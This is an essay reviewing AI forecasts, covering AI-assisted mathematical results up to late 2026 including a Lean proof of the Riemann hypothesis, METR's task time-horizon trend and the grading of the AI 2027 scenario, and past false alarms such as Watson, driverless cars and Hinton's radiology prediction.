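Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the 2025 medals revealed little about what AI could do. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, in which a higher number means a harder problem. The five problems that the models solved had ratings from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other Olympiad problems had reached since 2000. AI systems had already solved problems at least as hard as the first five:

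| System | Contest | Hardest problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 2024 Olympiad | 40 |
| Google's Deep Think | 2025 US Olympiad | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, best of four attempts | 2025 Olympiad | 25 |
| The experimental gold-medal models | 2025 Olympiad | 25 |

According to Epoch AI, the models solved the five problems by carefully applying obvious methods. On the first problem, Chen's solution removes one side of a triangle in a single sentence, while the models took paragraphs of algebra to do the same. The main advance was in reliability, since each model submitted one answer per problem and made no logical errors, without using a proof checker.

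This analysis was sound. The contest was badly designed for measuring progress because it had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it could not distinguish a model that had improved slightly from one that had improved greatly. Difficulty ratings also don't capture the medals' effect on mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the medals led mathematicians who had dismissed the models to try them.

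Others doubted that success in contests would lead to research results. A commenter on another early wager, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, guessed that AI had a 30% to 35% chance of gold, but wrote that proving a major theorem "requires quite different capabilities". Research does differ from contests, whose problems are already known to have short solutions, but the first well-known research result came only ten months after the medals.

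Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, expected this kind of progress. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, he argued that human-written examples alone cannot make a model superhuman. Developers also need a way to verify solutions that people could not have produced, which is available in mathematics but not in most other work. He thought progress might slow for a while first, but did not expect it to.

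### The results of 2026

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto with a reputation as a sceptic, had made a bet in March 2025. He gave odds of three to one that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. In February 2026 he wrote that he now expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Litt changed his mind before any of these results:

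| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 May | An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry |
| 10 July | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a public model, proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture |
| 19 July | Levent Alpöge, using Claude, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture |
| 1 August | OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased model |
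| 10 August | Anthropic published a result by Claude on the Riemann zeta function |
| September | OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
| 6 October | OpenAI released 706 results at once |

After the May result, the mathematician Thomas Bloom predicted similar successes in many other areas over the coming months and years. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the July proof fulfilled this prediction. The model found that proof in an hour, although a user had told it to work for at least eight. Bloom's timescale was loose, but he was right that the May result was not a fluke.

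The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. Under the conjecture, no two points can land in the same place if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. In the counterexample, the determinant is always −2, yet three points land in the same place, which anyone can confirm by calculation. Fortune (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, saw in the counterexample the potential for the "supermathematician" Szegedy had forecast. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained that such answers give the "how" without the "why".

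Even specialists at the leading companies underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Nature* on 21 May that Thang Luong of Google DeepMind considered 100-page proofs beyond current models. Luong hoped that AI and mathematicians might jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030.

In August, Litt called OpenAI's ten results "a big deal", according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) acknowledged the same results but said that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The essay made this claim only about the short term, and the claim held for about three months.

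By September, mathematicians were struggling to keep up with the news. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) says he was about to write a post when he heard that Fermat's Last Theorem had a computer-checked proof. He was preparing another the following week when the Navier–Stokes news broke, and he decided to write down his thoughts before bed rather than wait for the next announcement.

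### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes problem was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. Another was the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for many inputs *s* equals

1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here *s* can have an imaginary part as well as a real one. Mathematicians extend the function to other inputs. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the extended function equals zero only when the real part of *s* is ½, apart from one well-understood set of exceptions.

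The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the standard formula overestimates their number by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error at one trillion cannot exceed about 1.1 million, and the maximum error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

The August result looked much closer to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis than it was. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part ½, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2% after trying 650 ideas that failed. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, explained that even 100% would not be enough, because there are infinitely many zeros, and exceptions could still make up a negligible share of them. James Maynard, an Oxford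 number theorist, said there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis. He also praised Anthropic for crediting earlier work. AI companies had often failed to do so, which meant that Tao's word "trustworthy" did not yet apply to every AI co-author.

On 20 November, a hundred days after Howlett's article appeared, Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the organisations behind Lean had confirmed it by the next day with several checking programs. They also confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly, which ruled out the kind of mistranslation Szegedy had worried about.

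Maynard had said that the August methods would not prove the hypothesis, and he appears to have been right. Alpöge based the proof on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler version of the hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline of the work starts with a related result in OpenAI's October release and ends 41 days later, on 16 November. Anyone who took Maynard's remark to mean that the hypothesis would stay unproved for years was assuming that no other method would be found.

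The mathematician Alex Kontorovich had imagined such a proof in a 2023 lecture. His *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* describes as a nightmare the possibility that AI would produce a million-line, incomprehensible proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He gave no date, but he identified the problem mathematicians now have of learning something from a proof too long for anyone to read. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives the length of the proof made using Claude as over 250,000 pages. That is 2,500 times the length Luong had thought out of reach six months earlier, although a formal proof is far longer than the same argument in English.

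### Who expected it

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was about 2035. In July it had been in the 2040s. Many users never update their forecasts, so these dates lag behind what people believe. Mowshowitz therefore assumes that the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

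This excuse does not apply to other forecasts. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof would come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Number theorists had good reason to expect a long wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For decades they could not prove even the weaker statement that the zeta function's zeros stay a fixed distance away from real part 1, and most would have expected that proof to come first. That reasoning is sensible when people advance a field one step at a time, but a proof of the full hypothesis also settles the weaker statements.

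Some people had put earlier dates on record:

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of Harmonic, an AI company | By May 2025 | Navier–Stokes perhaps in 2026, Riemann perhaps in 2029 |
| Patrick Shafto of DARPA, a US defence research agency | February 2026 | A "Millennium prize age", marked "2027–2028?" |
| Traders on a play-money market | October 2025 | 11% for a proof involving AI by 2028 |
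| Traders on another | December 2025 | 13% that AI would prove one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027 |

The Harmonic forecast comes from an interview with Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, transcribed in *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem*. They named the right year for Navier–Stokes (transcribed as "Not via Stokes", almost certainly a mishearing) and came within three years on Riemann, closer than Tao or Metaculus. They also expected Olympiad gold in 2024 or 2025. But they were guessing, and they had reason to name early dates because their company was raising money to build AI for mathematics.

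Shafto, who ran a programme to speed up mathematics with AI, put question marks beside the dates he predicted in his slides *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*. His dates were slightly late too.

The play-money markets had few traders. The first, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, also required publication in a prestigious journal, which partly explains its low figure. The second, *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, had no such requirement, and its list included the Riemann hypothesis. Its traders' 13% forecast scores −2.94 bits, slightly worse than Yudkowsky's forecast on the Olympiad.

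None of these people predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The people working on it had the best information. Between 16 and 20 November, Alpöge had a finished proof while the public forecast was still 2035. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05%. Mowshowitz notes that Claude's biggest mistake was failing to consider why someone was asking, since a sudden, oddly specific question can be evidence that the event has already happened.

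Outsiders could still have made a better forecast than 2035. By mid-October they knew that AI had solved one Millennium problem and hundreds of lesser ones within five months. This evidence was not specific to the Riemann hypothesis, but it was a strong reason to make forecasts for every famous problem much earlier, and to put the chance of a solution in the next few months above negligible.

### The market on P versus NP

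Some forecasters then changed their minds very quickly, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had already shortened his timeline for AI in general largely because of mathematics. The biggest change was in a real-money market on P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. For example, it is easy to check that a school timetable has no clashes, but finding one that works may take an enormous search.

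Before the Riemann proof, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave a 5% chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028. A week after it, they gave more than 50%. Their odds rose by a factor of more than 19, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo's odds on scaling rose by a factor of six after GPT-3. To justify the traders' change, the Riemann proof would have to be more than 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is settled before 2028 as in one where it isn't.

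Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, though he thought the original 5% had been too low. He had no firm view on the new price for 2028. He objected most clearly to the 16% chance traders gave to a proof appearing and passing checks in the 37 days left in 2026, which he thought was too high. He thought the odds for 2029 and later were still too low.

The prices were also hard to reconcile with one another. A 16% chance every 37 days would imply an 85% chance by the end of 2027, well above the market's figure. Traders might have believed a rumour that somebody already had a proof, which would raise the chance of an announcement within weeks more than the chance of one later. Alpöge's four days of silence gave them some reason to suspect this. The software engineer and writer Patrick McKenzie, who reported the swing, said he had placed no bets partly because he had no better access to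 rumours than other buyers.

Another reason for caution is that researchers have proved that several broad families of techniques cannot settle P versus NP, so a solution needs a method outside all of them. The Riemann hypothesis had no comparable barrier, and mathematicians had already proved a simpler version of it, which gave Alpöge and Claude an argument to adapt.

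## How long a task AI can complete: readings of the trend, 2025–2026

The mathematical results of 2026 gave little indication of how much ordinary work AI could do, because a proof either passes a checker or fails it. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had proposed measuring this by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks a model can complete. People soon began projecting the trend in task length forward, and by late 2026 there was enough new data to check their forecasts.

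### How METR measured a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from several files, took a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took about an hour, and the hardest tasks took eight hours or more. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. For those tasks, it took the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counted as two hours long.

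METR then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve is equivalent to

odds of success = (*H* / *t*)ˢ

where *t* is the time a person needs and *s* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the odds are even. *H* is therefore the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. With a horizon of one hour and *s* at 1, a model has odds of 4 to 1 on a 15-minute task, or an 80% chance, and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

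A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long the model can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model succeeds about half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, but its success rate varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

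GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. By March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached about an hour. The horizon had doubled nearly eleven times in six years, or about once every seven months. If that rate continued, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

METR's graph became famous. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

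### Objections and METR's replies

Only 14 of the original tasks took a person eight hours or more, so there was little evidence about the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that took eight hours or more. This helped for a few months, but in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Critics also objected that the tasks were tidier than real work, and METR largely agreed. Each task came with complete instructions and a result that a computer could score. METR likened the people it had timed to new hires or freelancers, who would be slower than someone who already knew the project. It had found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR thought horizons across all valuable work probably differed by several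 orders of magnitude, but said in its defence that other fields showed similar exponential growth from different starting points.

The 50% standard is low, since few employers would keep a programmer who failed half the time. METR replied that horizons at 80% success were shorter but had grown at about the same rate. Measuring horizons at 99% success would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short. If one task in a hundred were faulty, a perfect model could not score above 99%.

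Later analyses found more wrong with the horizons themselves than with the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's calculations, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks took people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in timing people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One possible bias remained untested. If METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong too.

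Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy range in 2023 and 2024. Progress on METR's graph looked faster after that, when if anything it should have looked slower.

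### Seven hours or 27

A task horizon of one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months, would reach about seven hours by November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Release or report | Measured horizon | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
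|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | About 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 38 min | 2 h 23 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 2 h 12 min | 4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3 hours | 6 h 44 min |
| METR's report, November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | 7 h 15 min | 32 hours |

The length of task AI could complete grew from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, doubling every 4.2 months on average. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached 47 hours.

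The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Most of the human times in the new collection were estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But the new tasks cannot explain the whole difference, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours on the earlier ones. Its uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the low end was well above the three hours that the seven-month trend implied. Dividing 27 hours by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 still leaves almost 12.

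The seven-month trend therefore described past progress well but was too slow as a forecast. Using it in 2025 still gave a much more accurate forecast than assuming that progress would stop.

### Who expected the faster trend

METR's 2025 paper already noted that horizons had grown faster since 2024, doubling roughly every four months, though the estimate rested on only a few models. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had considered an eight-hour horizon by then a serious possibility, so he took GPT-5 as a sign of somewhat faster progress without large jumps.

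In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between about 15 and 40 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours only weeks later, she called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The January forecast now looks very good, and on the published numbers it was more accurate than her correction, though METR's harder tasks may have lowered the November figure.

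The boldest public forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and builds superintelligence by the year's end. The scenario assumed that the length of tasks AI could complete would double every four months at first, and that each doubling would be quicker than the last.

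That second assumption matters far more than the first. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 4 / 0.15, or about 27 months, after which the horizon is infinite. With a steady four-month doubling, the horizon would be about 108 hours after the same 27 months. Measurements up to November 2026 fit the steady version much better.

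### Grading *AI 2027*

| Claim in the scenario | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 75% in August, 80.9% by the end of the year |
| 65% on the computer-use test OSWorld | Mid-2025 | Late, but 72.6% by the end of the year |
| Four-hour tasks at 80% success | End of 2025 | Far too high. GPT-5 managed 25 minutes |
| Revenue of $45 billion for the leading company | 2026 | AI companies' revenue grew faster than in the scenario |
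| The public decides AI is "the next big thing" | Late 2026 | Broadly right, but too vague to score |
| AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches | Late 2026 | Right for most exercises with a checkable answer, unproven for open-ended projects |

Some readers gave up on the scenario early. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against the accelerating curve and could not see how any model would do eight times better by the end of the year, which no model did. Another noted that SWE-bench scores had risen from about 64% to 75% since the scenario came out, roughly half the expected improvement to 85%.

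*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, similarly concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group had also misjudged how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. It later explained that it had made its estimate before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

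After three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated in November that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2⁰·⁸).

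In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that a 1.7-fold speedup from AI put the world five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. They now expect an AI in 2027 that would let a company do without human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, the most confident of them, had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50%.

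The scenario deserves credit for naming research inside AI companies as the place to watch, and for stating in advance how fast that research should speed up. But the evidence that progress is now ahead of the scenario's schedule is much weaker than the evidence that it was behind. It rests on a single estimate for one company, and at the low end of METR's range the same calculation gives only 1.2, which would probably erase the lead. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

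The scenario's main prediction, superintelligence by the end of 2027, cannot be graded yet.

### Whether the trend carries over to real work

METR's November report also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of these evaluations useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But every model had been "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was now "borderline above the bar". Epoch AI ran a similar test with work its own staff do, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

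In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their employees' use of AI. He estimated that the horizon on real work, at 80% success, was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's measure were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The figures from *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long for both companies.

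METR had warned of a large gap. But the gap at OpenAI roughly tripled between June and October, which is a bigger problem for anyone extending the graph. METR had defended the trend by arguing that other kinds of work start from a different level but improve at a similar rate, and these figures suggest a slower rate. However, four months is a short period, and employees may have given the models harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

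### Patel, Erdil and Kapoor in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel had long been cautious. On the Limitless Podcast he had given a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 13 November 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

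Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want proofs, but they also want theories and good questions, which models have shown little sign of producing. AI companies mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. A model that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could be extremely valuable to them. The weak point is checking the results. A computer can check a proof with very little computing power, but finding out whether a training method works at full size may take a large share of a company's chips.

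Patel's critics complained that the models were nowhere near this useful in their own jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that the models are less productive because they learn poorly, and said it was "totally wrong" to think that current models could automate all office work. He claimed that they can speed up AI research first.

Patel's claim can be tested before 2030. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If Claude leads nearly all of that work by the end of 2027 and the company still progresses only about twice as fast as it used to, Patel is wrong, because something other than researchers' time is holding it back.

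In a debate with Kokotajlo published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Under the logarithmic score, Kokotajlo will gain at least 1.3 bits on Erdil if the explosion happens by then, and Erdil will gain at least 0.7 bits on Kokotajlo if it doesn't.

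A 20% forecast is compatible with either outcome, but if an AI company dismissed its human researchers before 2029 and then progressed faster, that would be strong evidence that 2040 is far too late. Some of Erdil's other predictions can be checked much sooner. By 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and robots that do simple chores such as folding laundry at about human speed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 have already been wrong about laundry. If neither exists at the end of 2027, even Erdil was too optimistic.

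Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a third position on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect models to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told a reporter that he was not surprised by the models' poor results on METR's judgement tasks.

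Naam's figures support them, and so does the long delay before electricity raised productivity in American factories. They would be wrong about the chasm if models mastered METR's judgement tasks within a year or two, as the models did with its programming tasks. Opus 5.5's improvement is a small step in that direction. They would be wrong about the pace if productivity across the economy rose sharply within two or three years of a new capability, before most firms had reorganised around it. Their view is least likely to hold at AI companies, because the people who build the models there are the first to use them and can change how they work without anyone else's permission.

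## False alarms, and whether people who were right once were right again

Between 2011 and 2017, several people with excellent records, or a close view of a new system, raised false alarms about AI in medicine and driverless cars. Past accuracy may therefore not be a reliable way to choose between the forecasts by Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil, which cannot be checked yet.

### Watson

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering program Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, winning $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. IBM immediately announced that it would adapt Watson for medicine, and expected the first products within 18 to 24 months. In 2013 its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, told colleagues she hoped Watson would earn $10 billion a year within ten years.

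IBM's Watson never came close to meeting expectations in medicine. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise its doctors and shelved the project in 2016. IBM agreed to sell much of its health business in 2022.

Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers and scored each one with many programs. It had learned how much weight to give each score from thousands of old quiz questions with known answers. Medicine had no such archive, because nobody can look up the correct treatment for a particular patient, and specialists often disagree. IBM's partners trained the company's cancer product partly on invented patient cases.

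IBM was right that computers would be able to answer difficult medical questions, which language models could do by the mid-2020s. But its forecast was about Watson's method, and language models used a different one.

### Driverless cars

| Who | Forecast or aim | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project, 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | A few passengers near Phoenix could ride without a driver |
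| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's cars still needed a driver's supervision |
| Ford, August 2016 | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford had none on sale or in service |
| John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | They provided almost none |

Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. The ability therefore existed by about the promised date, but only in one small area. By November 2026, five years after Zimmer's deadline, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune, though it had just paused freeway trips. Lyft gave roughly 16 million rides a week in 2024, so "most Lyft rides" would mean about 8 million, roughly 16 times Waymo's total.

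Part of the problem was visible in 2016, when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). Waymo's driverless total passed 270 million miles only in 2026. Companies could and did launch services on weaker evidence, but they had good reason to expand slowly.

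The roboticist Rodney Brooks was right to reject the early dates for driverless cars. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates up to 2050, and in Brooks (2019), *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, he began grading them every year. But he predicted that no driverless taxi would carry people between any two points in even part of a major American city before 2032. Waymo was doing this in San Francisco by 2024, although its cars can ask remote staff for advice, which Brooks regards as an important qualification. Gwern and Kokotajlo also became too pessimistic about driverless cars after the first deadlines passed.

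### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten.

The ten years in Hinton's forecast ended in late 2026, when hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. American programmes offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

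Some evidence supports this defence. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found at least as many cancers with 44% less reading work. But reading images took up only about 36% of radiologists' time in a 2013 study in Vancouver. Cutting that by 44% would free about 16% of their working day, which they could easily spend on the growing number of scans.

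Hinton's main mistake was to assume that once software could read scans well, hospitals would use it to replace radiologists. He knew a great deal about image recognition, but whether to stop training radiologists also depended on what their work involves, who is liable for mistakes and how many scans doctors order. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would have faced a shortage of radiologists.

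### Denrell and Fang on bold forecasters

Hinton's record is consistent with the argument made by the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation from a Wall Street Journal survey. The forecasts covered three years, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

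One economist correctly predicted six extreme outcomes, more than anyone else, but had the worst record overall. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the final round by predicting unusually high inflation. He had visited a Californian manufacturer that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that people had money to spend. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

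Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts, so they correctly predict more extreme events. Suppose inflation averages 3% and typically differs from that by one point, and each forecaster gets a clue that is typically wrong by one point. The best forecast is then halfway between the average and the clue. Someone whose clue suggests 5% should forecast 4%, but an overreactor forecasts 5%.

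If inflation then reaches 5.5%, there is a 69% chance that an overreactor predicted more than 5%, but only a 7% chance that a careful forecaster did. The overreactor becomes famous, but the careful forecaster is more useful because their average error over many years is under 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the overreactor.

This applies less well to AI, because inflation usually returns to normal after an extreme year, while AI benchmark scores have mostly kept rising. Forecasters who stayed close to past scores did badly. The survey data also covered only a few years. Still, the model is another reason to ask for a person's complete record.

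Chance alone produces many impressive records. Suppose a thousand forecasters with no skill each make five bold predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true. About 410 of them will be right at least once, 81 at least twice and nine at least three times.

Now suppose that 20 of the thousand do have skill, and that half of their bold predictions come true:

| Correct predictions out of five | Unskilled people | Skilled people | Share with skill |
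|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 401 | 19 | 5% |
| At least two | 80 | 16 | 17% |
| At least three | 8 | 10 | 54% |
| At least four | fewer than 1 | 4 | 89% |

One success is weak evidence of skill. Two are still more likely to be due to luck than skill, as Denrell says of bold predictions in general, but a third or fourth makes skill considerably more likely.

### Reviews of old AI forecasts

The most cited review of AI forecasts seemed to show that expertise did not help. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence. They reported that 34% of experts' predictions and 39% of non-experts' put this 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed followed a similar pattern. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives,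 since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person was an expert, so Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by occupation:

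| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, but the numbers are small and don't measure who was right. People who expect general AI soon are also more likely to work on it. A newer forecast can resemble failed ones and still be right. Someone who said in 2012 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for between 2028 and 2037, which looks quite reasonable in late 2026.

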